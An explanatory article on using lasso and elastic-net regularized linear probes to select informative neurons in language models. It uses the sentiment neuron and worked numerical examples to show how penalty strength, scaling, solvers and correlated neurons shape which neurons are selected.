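# Lasso and elastic-net probes for selecting informative neurons

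## What is a regularized probe, and how does it select neurons?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech or a review's sentiment, from the activations of a neural network whose own weights stay frozen. A regularized probe is a linear probe trained with a penalty on large weights. The penalty pushes many of the probe's weights to zero or close to it, and researchers then report the neurons that keep large weights as the place where the network encodes the property. The usual penalties, both borrowed from statistics, are the lasso, or L1 penalty, and the elastic net, which adds the ridge, or L2, penalty to the lasso.

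A famous early case is the "sentiment neuron". In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent language model to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. Such a model reads text step by step and keeps a running summary of it, in this case as 4,096 numbers, each held by one unit. They then fitted a logistic regression classifier with an L1 penalty to predict sentiment from these numbers. They chose L1 because it improved accuracy when labels were scarce, not to locate particular units. But the classifier "used surprisingly few of the learned units", according to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), and a closer look led the team to a single unit. A threshold on that unit classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with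 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

The "surprisingly few" neurons that a lasso selects can still number about a hundred. The documentation of *sentiment discovery*, Nvidia's reproduction of the work in code, includes sample output from an L1 probe on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. The probe kept 107 of 4,096 neurons and scored 91.27% on the test sentences, while its top neuron alone scored 86.71%. The lasso selected all 107, and a person then had to decide to single out the top one.

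### From activations to weights

To train a probe, the researcher runs labelled text through the frozen network and records the activations in a table. The table has one row per word or per text, one column per neuron, and a column for the labels. For the sentiment neuron, each row held the network's state after the last byte of a review. For part of speech, each row holds the activations for one word in its sentence.

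"Neuron" here means one column of that table, which is one coordinate of an activation vector. This usage follows *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018; in print 2019), which introduced linguistic correlation analysis (LCA). In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) define the word just as broadly, as any single output dimension of any component. By that definition, one layer of the language model BERT-base has 768 neurons and one of its attention heads has 64. Other researchers reserve the word for the units inside a network's feed-forward layers.

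Logistic regression turns a row of the table into a probability. It multiplies each activation z by a weight w, adds up the products together with a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_D z_D

probability of the label = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss small. With more than two labels (noun, verb, determiner and so on), the probe has a separate weight vector for each label, so one neuron can have a large weight for verbs and a weight of zero for nouns.

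Dalvi and colleagues chose a linear classifier because its weights are easy to interpret. If one activation rises by 1 and the others stay the same, the score changes by exactly that neuron's weight. With a weight of 0.7, this rise roughly doubles the odds of the label. With a weight of −0.7 it roughly halves them, and with a weight of zero it has no effect. The sign gives only the direction of the change, so the absolute value |w| serves as the measure of importance.

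Because a weight assumes that all the other neurons stay put, it describes what a neuron adds to them, which can differ a lot from what the neuron could do alone. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) re-examined the sentiment neuron and plotted the probe's weights, and one unit stood out. Yet when they trained a separate classifier on each neuron, they found others that rivalled it. A neuron with a small weight may be uninformative, or it may carry information that other neurons already provide.

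### The penalties

An ordinary probe with thousands of neurons gives almost all of them some weight, and with few labelled examples it will fit noise. A penalty adds a price for weight. All the probes discussed here minimize some version of the same objective:

average loss + λ1 × (sum of |w|) + (λ2/2) × (sum of w²)

This is the lasso when λ2 is zero, ridge when λ1 is zero, and the elastic net when both are positive. The penalty normally excludes the constant b.

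The L1 and L2 penalties affect small weights differently. Reducing a weight from 2.1 to 2.0 lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1 and the L2 penalty by 0.205 (each times its λ). Reducing a weight from 0.1 to zero also lowers the L1 penalty by 0.1, but it lowers the L2 penalty by only 0.005. Because the L2 penalty changes so little near zero, ridge leaves small weights nonzero, while the lasso sets many of them to exactly zero.

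The form of the objective varies between papers, so reported values of λ are not directly comparable. Dalvi and colleagues sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, and they do not halve the L2 term. With n examples, their λ1 corresponds to λ1/n in the formula above and their λ2 to 2λ2/n, so the same value can mean a far weaker penalty in their version. The Python library scikit-learn uses an inverse strength, C, so a small C means a strong penalty. For a lasso probe, λ1 = 1/(nC).

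The lasso and elastic net were developed for statistical regression, not for neural networks. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced the lasso to produce models that predict well and are easy to interpret. Choosing the best subset of variables gave interpretable models, but a small change in the data could produce a very different subset. Ridge regression was stable but kept every variable. The lasso was meant to be both stable and interpretable, and in the paper's example on prostate cancer patients, it kept three of eight clinical measures. *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) was motivated by gene data, which has thousands of genes, often fewer than 100 samples, and groups of genes that rise and fall together. The lasso tends to keep one gene from such a group, so the elastic net adds an L2 term that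 allows the whole group to enter the model.

A table of activations is much like a table of gene measurements, and Dalvi and colleagues applied the elastic net to activations from translation and language models. They expected some properties to be concentrated in a few specialized neurons and others to be spread over many, and they wanted a penalty that could accommodate both. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) describes the lasso as suited to finding "focused" neurons and ridge as suited to finding groups. The choice of penalty therefore partly determines whether a probe selects a few neurons or a large group. A strong enough lasso penalty selects only a few neurons even for a property that the network spreads over hundreds.

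### Why the activations need one scale

Suppose two neurons carry the same information, but neuron A's activations have a standard deviation of 10 and neuron B's have a standard deviation of 0.1. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, A needs a weight of 0.1 and B needs a weight of 10. For the same contribution to the score, B's L1 penalty is 100 times as large as A's, and its L2 penalty is 10,000 times as large.

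This produces opposite errors depending on whether the probe has a penalty. Without one, ranking neurons by |w| puts B far above A, although the two are equally useful. With one, the large weight B needs is penalized so heavily that B may drop out altogether. Multiplying each trained weight by its neuron's standard deviation corrects the unpenalized ranking, but it cannot restore a neuron that the penalty has already removed.

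The standard remedy is to put every column on one scale before training by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Tibshirani's definition of the lasso and Zou and Hastie's definition of the elastic net both use standardized variables. Standardizing is especially important when a probe covers several layers at once, because the variance of activations differs strikingly from layer to layer. Sajjad and colleagues point this out and recommend the normalization before any kind of neuron probing. However, it also amplifies the noise in a nearly constant neuron to the same size as the signal in other neurons.

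Radford and colleagues only passed each value through the tanh function, which confines it to between −1 and 1. This limits the activations but doesn't equalize their spread, so a unit that varies across the whole range can still influence the prediction with a smaller weight, and therefore a smaller penalty, than one that barely varies. On IMDB reviews, the sentiment unit's values form two well-separated humps, one for each sentiment. Some of its prominence in the probe may therefore come from its wide variation, in addition to the information it carries.

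### Two ways to get from weights to a set of neurons

A trained probe assigns weights to neurons, and we need a rule for selecting neurons based on those weights before we can claim that "these neurons encode the property."

One rule keeps every neuron with a non-zero weight. It only makes sense with an L1 term, and the penalty strength determines the number of selected neurons, k, so k isn't chosen directly. In Nvidia's run, 107 neurons remained at the strength used. The other rule ranks the neurons by |w| and applies a cutoff, such as the top 30 or the point where the neurons above it hold a given share of the total weight. LCA uses a cutoff based on share of total weight. Ranking works with any penalty, including ridge, and Fan and colleagues use it for lasso, ridge and elastic-net probes.

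The rules can give quite different sets from the same probe. A neuron with a weight of 0.001 is selected under the non-zero rule but would rarely survive a cut by rank. A ranking can't order neurons whose weights are all zero, so a cut at 200 is meaningless if the lasso kept only 107. The number of neurons, k, can also be set without adjusting the penalty. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* trains "k-sparse" probes on language models, with k fixed in advance and as low as one.

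### Three claims that are easy to run together

When a paper reports that a probe has found the neurons for a property, it may be making any of three claims:

- **Prediction:** the selected neurons are enough to predict the property.
- **Exclusivity:** they are the only neurons that carry it.
- **Use:** the network itself relies on them when it produces its output.

A probe's accuracy directly measures only how well its neurons predict a property, and it should be compared with the accuracy of randomly chosen neurons. Fan and colleagues trained classifiers on small sets of BERT neurons to recognize parts of speech. The top 30 neurons from a lasso probe gave an average accuracy of 0.93, against 0.81 for 30 random neurons. With 100 neurons, the averages were 0.96 and 0.92. The lasso does pick better than chance, but because 100 random neurons do almost as well, a high score for 100 selected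 neurons is weak evidence that those neurons are special.

The sentiment neuron passes the prediction test easily. Exclusivity is another matter. Radford and colleagues inferred from the small gap on IMDB that almost all of the model's information about sentiment sat in the one unit. Donnelly and Roegiest checked this on the original model by deleting the unit from the table and training the classifier again. Accuracies are in percent:

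| Test set | All neurons | Sentiment neuron alone | All but the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 91.76 | 88.52 | 91.87 |
| Rotten Tomatoes short reviews | 87.52 | 84.52 | 86.96 |
| Customer reviews | 91.38 | 88.33 | 90.72 |
| IMDB | 92.28 | 91.46 | 91.77 |

Deleting the sentiment neuron never lowers the score by as much as one percentage point, and on SST it raises the score slightly. The single neuron also comes closest to the full set on IMDB, and trails it by about three points on the other three test sets. Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 100 neurons at random, 1,000 times, and most of the draws beat the sentiment neuron on SST. That comparison is a little unfair because it sets a hundred neurons against one, and it is still remarkable that one neuron does nearly as well as a hundred random ones, but other neurons clearly carry sentiment information too.

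Later work raises another difficulty for exclusivity. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment in GPT-2 small, a transformer language model, as a single direction in the vector that the layers pass forward, with various neurons writing to it. A direction can span many coordinates. If a property is represented this way, a list of coordinates is an awkward description of its location, even if the list predicts the property well.

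Training a probe cannot show whether the network uses a neuron, because the probe is trained only on recorded activations and labels, not on the network's output. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletions do not show this either, because they removed the neuron from the classifier and not from the language model. Testing use requires intervening in the network. Radford and colleagues did this by fixing the sentiment unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote reviews, which came out mostly positive or mostly negative, respectively. This is good evidence that the unit can steer the text, but it does not show how much the model depends on the unit in ordinary operation.

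Interventions also need controls. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), which combines probing with steering and the removal of activation subspaces, warns that removing two subspaces of equal dimension can disturb the activations by different amounts. A larger drop in performance may therefore reflect a larger disturbance, or the loss of sentiment information that the removed subspace shared with other directions.

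## How does the strength of an L1 penalty decide how many neurons are selected?

A lasso probe gives a neuron a non-zero weight only if that weight would reduce the probe's error by more than it adds to the penalty. Increasing the penalty strength, λ1, raises this threshold, which generally reduces the number of selected neurons, k. At a different λ1, Nvidia's sentiment probe would have kept more or fewer than 107 neurons.

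### Why some weights are exactly zero

Suppose a neuron's weight is zero, and raise it by a tiny amount ε. The penalty rises by λ1 × ε. The average loss falls by about g × ε, where

g = the average over all examples of (the neuron's activation × the remaining error)

The remaining error is the label minus the prediction, which in logistic regression is 1 or 0 minus the predicted probability. For a standardized neuron, g is the covariance between its activations and the remaining error, which people often loosely call a correlation. If g is below λ1, a nonzero weight would add more to the penalty than it takes off the loss, so the best weight is zero. The same comparison applies to a negative g and a negative weight, so only the size of g matters.

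Once training has reached the minimum, every neuron meets one of two conditions:

- If its weight is zero, |g| is at most λ1.
- If its weight is not zero, |g| equals λ1 exactly, and g has the same sign as the weight.

*The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (Ryan Tibshirani, 2012) states these conditions for squared loss and a broad class of other losses, including logistic loss. The paper sums the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, so its λ is n times the λ1 used here.

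The second condition gives every selected neuron the same covariance with the remaining error, however informative the neuron is. A more informative neuron starts with a larger g, so its weight has to grow further before the error it explains brings g down to λ1.

Ridge has no such threshold, because the L2 penalty on a tiny weight is negligible next to g × ε. For the same reason, the L2 part of an elastic net leaves the threshold at λ1, although λ2 changes the other weights and therefore the remaining error.

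### Soft thresholding

The calculation is easy to do by hand if the neurons are uncorrelated with each other, because giving weight to one neuron then has no effect on the g of another. Take standardized neurons, a standardized label and squared loss (half the average squared error). A neuron whose correlation with the label is r starts with g = r. Giving it a weight w reduces g to r − w. A positive weight has to leave g equal to λ1, so w = r − λ1. Covering negative correlations as well, the formula is

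w = sign(r) × max(|r| − λ1, 0)

This is the soft-threshold formula. It moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, λ1, and stops at zero. Here are the weights it gives to five neurons at three penalty strengths:

| Correlation with the label | Weight at λ1 = 0.30 | Weight at λ1 = 0.15 | Weight at λ1 = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
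| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **k** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

All three columns use the same neurons and activations, but someone might report that two neurons encode the property after running only the first probe, or four after running only the last. The correlations fall off gradually, with no natural cutoff.

Under the same assumptions, ridge divides every weight by 1 + λ2. With λ2 = 1, the five weights are 0.25, 0.175, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.025. k stays at five no matter how large λ2 gets.

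### The strongest penalty that selects anything

In the example, the probe selects no neurons once λ1 reaches 0.50, the largest correlation. In general, this happens once λ1 reaches the largest |g| in a probe whose weights are all zero, leaving only the constant b.

For logistic loss with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the limit has a neat form. The empty probe predicts 0.5 every time, so the remaining error is +½ on positive examples and −½ on negative ones. Averaging activation times error over both halves of the data gives

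g = ¼ × (mean activation on positive examples − mean activation on negative examples)

The probe therefore selects no neurons once λ1 reaches a quarter of the largest difference between class means, measured in standard deviations of the neuron. If that difference is one standard deviation, any λ1 of 0.25 or more leaves the probe empty. As λ1 falls below the limit, the neuron with the largest difference always enters first. A researcher could find this neuron without training a probe, by comparing class means one neuron at a time. The joint fit starts to affect which neurons are selected only when the second neuron enters.

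If a share π of the examples is positive, the factor ¼ becomes π(1 − π), which is 0.09 for a label that applies to one word in ten. At the same λ1, a neuron then needs a much larger difference between class means to be selected. Comparing k for common nouns with k for a rare part of speech at one fixed penalty is therefore misleading, since rarity alone can reduce the number of neurons selected.

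In scikit-learn, C is the inverse of the penalty strength, so the limit is a minimum value of C. The function *l1_min_c* computes this minimum from the data, and any C above it is certain to select at least one neuron.

### The regularization path

Starting at the limit and gradually lowering λ1 produces a sequence of probes called the regularization path. A neuron joins when its |g| reaches the falling threshold. For squared loss, each weight changes linearly with λ1 between the points where neurons join or leave, and the LARS (least angle regression) algorithm jumps from one of these points to the next. As Tibshirani describes it, LARS computes at each step the λ1 at which the next neuron would join and the λ1 at which a selected neuron's weight would cross zero. It then moves to the larger value, which comes first as the penalty falls. For logistic loss, the weights change nonlinearly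 between these points, but neurons join and leave in the same way.

Because neurons can leave, k need not rise steadily as the penalty weakens. A small example shows how. Neurons P and Q each have a correlation of 0.50 with the label and are uncorrelated with each other. Neuron R has a correlation of 0.56 with the label and of 0.60 with both P and Q. With squared loss, the path runs as follows:

| λ1 | Selected neurons | k |
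|---|---|---|
| 0.56 and above | none | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.41 | R | 1 |
| 0.41 to 0.20 | P, Q and R | 3 |
| 0.20 to 0.02 | P and Q | 2 |
| below 0.02 | P, Q and R (R now negative) | 3 |

R enters first because it mixes the information in P and Q, which makes it the best single predictor. Once P and Q have enough weight, R adds nothing more and drops out. So the first neuron to enter can be missing from a larger set selected from the same data, even though it looks like the best candidate for "the" neuron of a property.

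Paths can be much more complicated than this one. Tibshirani reports a proof by Mairal and Yu that a path over D variables can take as many as (3^D + 1)/2 steps, and that some datasets reach this number. For five neurons that is 122 steps, although five neurons form only 32 subsets. In that worst case, the path repeatedly returns to the same subsets with different coefficient signs.

The number of examples also limits k. If the activations vary continuously, the lasso gives at most n neurons a non-zero weight when there are n examples, and this holds for logistic loss too. Each column of the table has n numbers, so among more than n columns, some are weighted sums of others. The probe can shift weight between these columns, without changing its predictions or raising the penalty, until one of the weights reaches zero.

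The ceiling matters because networks are wide. The language model Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, which makes 131,072 neurons in a table that covers all layers. A lasso probe trained on 1,000 sentences can select at most about 1,000 of them, under 1%, even if the model spreads the property over all 131,072. A small selected set is then no evidence that the network concentrates the property in a few places. (Which neurons make the cut can also be close to arbitrary when several are strongly correlated.)

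### How the software reaches exact zeros

If a researcher adds the L1 term to the loss and runs ordinary gradient descent, small weights hover around zero without settling on it. The penalty pushes a weight of 0.0003 as hard as a weight of 3, so the next step carries the smaller weight past zero. The probe ends up with thousands of tiny weights, and k depends on the cutoff below which the researcher treats a weight as zero. Standard solvers avoid this by building soft thresholding into the update.

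Coordinate descent adjusts one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. With squared loss, the best value for that weight is again given by the soft-threshold formula. The solver computes the neuron's covariance with the error left by the other neurons, shrinks it toward zero by λ1 without crossing zero, and divides by the neuron's average squared activation (which is 1 after standardizing). It cycles through the neurons until the weights barely change. According to scikit-learn's *Linear Models*, the library's lasso for squared loss uses coordinate descent, as does liblinear, one of its solvers for logistic regression.

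Proximal methods update all the weights together. They take an ordinary gradient step on the loss alone and then soft-threshold every weight by λ1 times the step size. With λ1 = 0.10 and a step size of 0.5, the threshold is 0.05, so a weight that is 0.03 after the gradient step becomes exactly zero. The saga solver is a proximal method, and it is the only solver in scikit-learn that can fit a logistic regression with an elastic net.

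The choice of solver can slightly change which neurons are selected. Liblinear penalizes the constant b along with the weights, which is listed as a drawback in the library's guide, and saga performs poorly when columns have different scales. Any solver that stops too early can also return a set that a few more passes would have changed. Two runs with the same C may therefore select different neurons near the threshold.

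### What a value of C means

The regression class in scikit-learn takes λ1 directly, as the parameter alpha. The logistic regression class takes C instead, where λ1 = 1/(nC), so the strength of the penalty depends on the number of examples n as well as on C. With C = 1 and 2,000 examples, λ1 is 0.0005. With C = 0.005 and 6,000 examples, it is 0.033, about 67 times as strong. If C is fixed, the penalty is weaker on datasets with more examples. Within one dataset, a smaller C sets more weights to zero, as scikit-learn's *L1 Penalty and Sparsity in Logistic Regression* demonstrates on small images of handwritten digits.

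The threshold of 0.0005 at C = 1 does very little to keep noise out. A neuron unrelated to the label still has some covariance with it in a finite sample. For standardized neurons and balanced classes, the typical size of this accidental g in an empty probe is 0.5/√n, or 0.011 with 2,000 examples. That is more than 20 times the threshold, so about 96% of pure-noise neurons would exceed it. Not all of them would be selected, because the remaining error shrinks as neurons join the probe. At C = 0.005 with 6,000 examples, the typical accidental g is 0.0065 and the threshold is five times as high, so chance alone would rarely bring in a neuron, even from a table with 100,000 columns.

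More data makes the problem worse if C stays the same. Quadrupling the number of examples halves the accidental covariances but divides the threshold by four, so useless neurons can pass it more easily and the list of selected neurons usually gets longer. To keep λ1 constant, C has to shrink in inverse proportion to n.

### Shrinkage and refitting

Soft thresholding also shrinks the weights of the neurons it keeps. At λ1 = 0.30, the neuron with a correlation of 0.50 gets a weight of 0.20, and the neuron with a correlation of 0.35 gets 0.05. The ratio of their true contributions is about 1.4 to 1, but the ratio of their weights is 4 to 1. The order is right in this simple case, but the distorted proportions matter for any method that selects neurons by their share of the total weight.

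Shrinkage also makes the probe's accuracy understate how informative its neurons are. A sparse lasso probe can be inaccurate because it selected the wrong neurons or because it gave the right ones weights that are far too small, and accuracy alone does not show which.

Researchers usually correct this shrinkage by using the lasso only to select neurons. They discard its weights and train a second probe on the selected neurons, with a mild L2 penalty or none. In the example, an unpenalized second probe would restore the weights of 0.50 and 0.35. The strength of the L1 penalty then determines only which neurons are selected, and a separate setting controls the size of the weights. Measuring the second probe's accuracy still requires fresh test data, because the lasso selected neurons that fit the training data well.

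Without refitting, shrinkage also affects the choice of λ1. Researchers usually choose it by cross-validation, which tries a range of strengths and keeps the one that predicts held-out examples best. But a penalty strong enough to exclude useless neurons also shrinks the weights of useful ones too far. Weakening it improves the predictions but lets in extra neurons, so the best λ1 for prediction is often too weak to select only the useful ones. Statistical criteria such as AIC and BIC, which penalize each extra variable, take less compute than cross-validation. However, according to scikit-learn's documentation, they tend to break down when there are more features than samples. This is the normal situation for a probe over many layers.

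Another option is to include k, the number of selected neurons, in the score used to choose a probe. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses elastic-net probes to look for neurons linked to invented references, and its score penalizes the proportion of neurons with non-zero weights. This favours short lists, but how short depends on how strong the penalty is.

### Aiming at a chosen number of neurons

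Researchers can also fix k first and search for the penalty that produces it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) did this to study whether language models' activations distinguish grammatical sentences from merely probable ones. For example, "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but the mistake is common, so a model trained to predict text may learn to give the sentence a fairly high probability.

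The training data were 50,000 sentences from Wall Street Journal articles and Project Gutenberg books, plus a damaged copy of each, made by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Claude Opus 4.6 checked a sample and judged about 94% of the damaged sentences in it ungrammatical. The probe's input was the hidden state at the last token of the sentence. In this study, a neuron is one coordinate of one layer's hidden state.

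They first established that the models contained a grammaticality signal to locate. For each of six models with one to nine billion parameters, they trained an ordinary L2 probe on each layer and tested the best one on benchmarks built by linguists. One of these, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in a single grammatical detail. On BLiMP, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with about 0.60 for the model's own sentence probabilities. AUC is the chance that a random grammatical sentence scores higher than a random ungrammatical one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes trained only on English also worked on other languages. On Swedish, the probe for Gemma-2-9B reached an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for the model's probabilities.

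The sentence probabilities did better than the probe when both sentences in a pair were grammatical but only one was plausible, such as an actor winning an award and an actor winning a battle. The probe was therefore not just a better measure of how likely a sentence is.

For the lasso, Wang and colleagues joined the hidden states of all layers into one table and set targets of 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 0.5% of all neurons. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 131,072 neurons, those targets come to 14, 66, 132 and 656. They adjusted the L1 penalty and retrained until the number of selected neurons was within 5% of the target. This allows a margin of 32 neurons either way at the largest target, but at the smallest the search has to select exactly 14. The repeated training took about eight hours, more than half the time for all the probing experiments in the paper.

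They then refitted an L2 probe on the selected neurons, with its own penalty tuned on held-out data. They also drew 30 random sets of k neurons, trained the same kind of L2 probe on each, and averaged the results. Fixing k keeps the lasso's set and the random sets the same size, and the probes are trained the same way, so any difference in score comes from which neurons are in the set. If C were arbitrary and the random sets had some other convenient size, the difference could also come from the number of neurons.

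The selected neurons beat the random ones on BLiMP, and the gap was widest for the smallest sets. Probes on roughly ten neurons still worked well. But the random sets also did respectably, and the paper takes this as a sign that information about grammaticality is spread across most layers. It also suggests that grammaticality may be localized to "a handful of neurons", but the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers chose ten as a target, so the result doesn't show that the model itself confines the information to about ten neurons. If random neurons also carry the information, the selected ones are good samples of it but not the only neurons that have it.

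The selected neurons come from many layers but are concentrated in the last one, which is puzzling because the best single-layer probes came from the middle of the models. Scale may explain this. The paper's appendix specifies standardized activations for the single-layer probes but does not mention them for the lasso probe. If the lasso used raw activations, and the last layer's were larger, its neurons would have needed smaller weights and incurred a smaller penalty. Alternatively, the last layer may hold a few unusually informative neurons even though the middle layers are better as a whole. Running the lasso with and without standardization would distinguish these explanations.

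### Leaving C at 1.0

Many researchers don't search for the penalty strength that selects a target number of neurons, k. Scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* uses an L2 penalty by default, so researchers who want a lasso have to specify L1, but they can leave C, which controls the penalty's strength, at its default of 1.0.

In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) trained L1 probes with C = 1.0 on positive and negative words, but only to rank a model's layers by how well they predict sentiment. This setting was harmless because the L1 term was there to limit overfitting, and the number of zero weights did not matter. To select neurons within a layer, they switched to XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, partly on the grounds that L1 probes typically keep a broader set. That argument is weak as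 it stands, because the number of neurons the lasso keeps depends on C, and a small enough C will leave one or none.

The penalty strength has more influence when the lasso does the selecting. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used L1 probes on 23 language models to find feed-forward neurons linked to getting stuck in repetition and to sycophancy, which means going along with whatever the user believes. They kept mainly the neurons with positive weights. At any fixed C, the size of each selected set would depend on the number of training examples as well as the model, so differences in size between datasets would have no clear meaning. When they needed sets of equal size for a comparison, they took the K neurons with the largest positive weights.

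That makes the sizes equal, but it does not give the same neurons as a lasso tuned to the same number. At λ1 = 0.10, P and Q both have a weight of 0.40 and R has a weight of zero, so keeping only the largest weight returns P or Q. Raising the lasso penalty until k = 1 returns R instead. R is the best predictor on its own, while P and Q contribute most to a probe that can use several neurons. A researcher should therefore prefer R for monitoring a single neuron, but look at P and Q to understand how the larger probe works.

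## Why does the L1 penalty choose arbitrarily among correlated neurons?

When two neurons carry nearly the same information, a lasso probe can predict about equally well from either one. Which one gets the weight then depends on incidental details, such as the order in which the solver updates the weights or the particular sentences in the training data.

### Identical neurons

Suppose neurons A and B have exactly the same activations on every example. The probe's predictions then depend only on the sum of their two weights. If that sum is 0.40, the weights can be 0.40 and 0, 0.20 and 0.20, or 0 and 0.40. These splits, and all others without a negative weight, have the same loss and the same penalty, 0.40 × λ1. A split such as 0.50 and −0.10 makes the same predictions but has a penalty of 0.60 × λ1, so it can't be the minimum.

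The splits are equally good, so which one is returned depends on the solver. Suppose A and B each have a correlation of 0.50 with the label, and the probe uses squared loss with λ1 = 0.10. Coordinate descent starts with all weights at zero. If it updates A first, A gets a weight of 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. B's covariance with the remaining error is then 0.10, which doesn't exceed λ1, so B stays at zero. If it updates B first, B gets 0.40 and A stays at zero. A proximal method updates both weights together and ends with 0.20 each. Researchers using the same data and penalty could therefore report A alone, B alone, or both.

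Ryan Tibshirani shows that a lasso problem has either one solution or infinitely many. When there are many, they all make the same predictions on the training data and have the same total absolute weight, and no variable has a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another. But the solutions can select different variables. In an example with five data points and ten variables, two algorithms minimized the same objective, but one kept four variables and the other kept three.

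But exact ties are rare. If the entries of the table come from a continuous distribution, the lasso solution is unique with probability one, regardless of the number of neurons and examples. Tibshirani proves this for both squared and logistic loss. Ties remain possible when the values are discrete or have been processed. For instance, some networks use an activation function that turns every negative input into zero. If two neurons in such a network are active only on the same single sentence in the dataset, their columns become identical after standardizing.

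The choice between correlated neurons can be arbitrary even when the solution is unique. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to B's activations gives the problem a single solution, but the noise helps determine what that solution is. The solution is unique only for this table of activations, and a new sample of text gives a new table with its own unique solution.

### Nearly identical neurons

Now let A and B have a correlation of 0.95 with each other. A has a correlation of 0.50 with the label and B has 0.47. With squared loss, A enters the probe when λ1 falls to 0.50, and its weight is then 0.50 − λ1. B's covariance with the remaining error is

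0.47 − 0.95 × (0.50 − λ1)

B can enter with a positive weight only when this reaches λ1, which happens at

λ1 = (0.47 − 0.95 × 0.50) / (1 − 0.95) = −0.10

A penalty strength can't be negative, so B never gets a positive weight. At penalty strengths below about 0.0026, B gets a small negative weight, even though its activations rise with the label. For almost the whole path, the lasso selects only A, and B looks as irrelevant as a pure-noise neuron.

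The lasso doesn't always keep just one of two near-duplicates, though. If B's correlation with the label is 0.49 instead of 0.47, the same formula gives 0.30, so B joins A once λ1 falls below that. The dividing line is 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475, which is the correlation B would have if it knew nothing about the label beyond what it shares with A. Here are the weights at λ1 = 0.10 as B's correlation with the label varies and everything else stays the same:

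| B's correlation with the label | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| 0.53 | 0 | 0.43 |

A change of 0.06 in one correlation switches the probe from selecting only A to selecting only B. Sampling error can easily produce changes of this size. With 100 examples, the standard error of the difference between the two correlations is about 0.028, so the original gap of 0.03 is about one standard error. Even if the true correlations are 0.50 and 0.47, B will have the higher sample correlation in roughly one sample in seven.

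More data helps with this pair. With 2,000 examples the standard error falls to about 0.006, and A will almost always win. But a table with 100,000 columns may contain many pairs whose true gaps are far smaller than 0.006, and for those the choice remains close to a coin toss. And where A does win reliably, its lead over B is still only 0.03, which is a thin basis for saying that A encodes the property and B doesn't. (An L2 term makes the division of weight much less sensitive to such gaps.)

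### How an irrelevant neuron gets in

With more than two neurons, the lasso can also select a neuron that adds no predictive information beyond the others, even with unlimited data.

The earlier example with neurons P, Q and R can be repeated with only R's correlation with the label changed, from 0.56 to 0.60. P and Q are uncorrelated with each other, and each has a correlation of 0.50 with the label. R is 0.6 × P + 0.6 × Q plus unrelated noise, and its correlation of 0.60 with the label now comes entirely from P and Q. The best unpenalized probe therefore gives P and Q a weight of 0.50 each, and R a weight of zero.

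The lasso never selects that set. At every nonzero penalty, it selects nothing, R alone, or all three neurons. As the penalty decreases, R again enters first, at λ1 = 0.60, and P and Q join at 0.35. From then on, R's weight is about 0.71 × λ1, so it reaches zero only when the penalty does.

Suppose the probe selected only P and Q. The penalty would hold their weights below 0.50, so some of the information they carry would remain in the error. Each would have a covariance of exactly λ1 with that error, as every selected neuron must. R contains 0.6 of each, so its covariance would be 0.6 × λ1 + 0.6 × λ1 = 1.2 × λ1. This exceeds the threshold of λ1, so the probe must also select R, which makes up for part of the shrinkage in P's and Q's weights.

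Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, turned this into a general test, the irrepresentable condition. They assume that the label is a weighted sum of some relevant variables plus noise, and that all other variables have a true weight of zero. The lasso can recover the relevant set reliably, given enough data, only if every irrelevant variable satisfies

|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ s| < 1

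C₁₁ contains the correlations among the relevant variables, C₂₁ contains the correlations of the irrelevant variables with the relevant ones, and s lists the signs of the true weights, +1 or −1. The product C₂₁C₁₁⁻¹ gives the weights for predicting an irrelevant variable from the relevant ones. For R, these weights are 0.6 and 0.6. Both true weights are positive, so the total is 1.2 and the condition fails. If the total stays below 1 by a fixed margin, the lasso with a suitable penalty will select the right set with probability approaching 1 as the amount of data grows.

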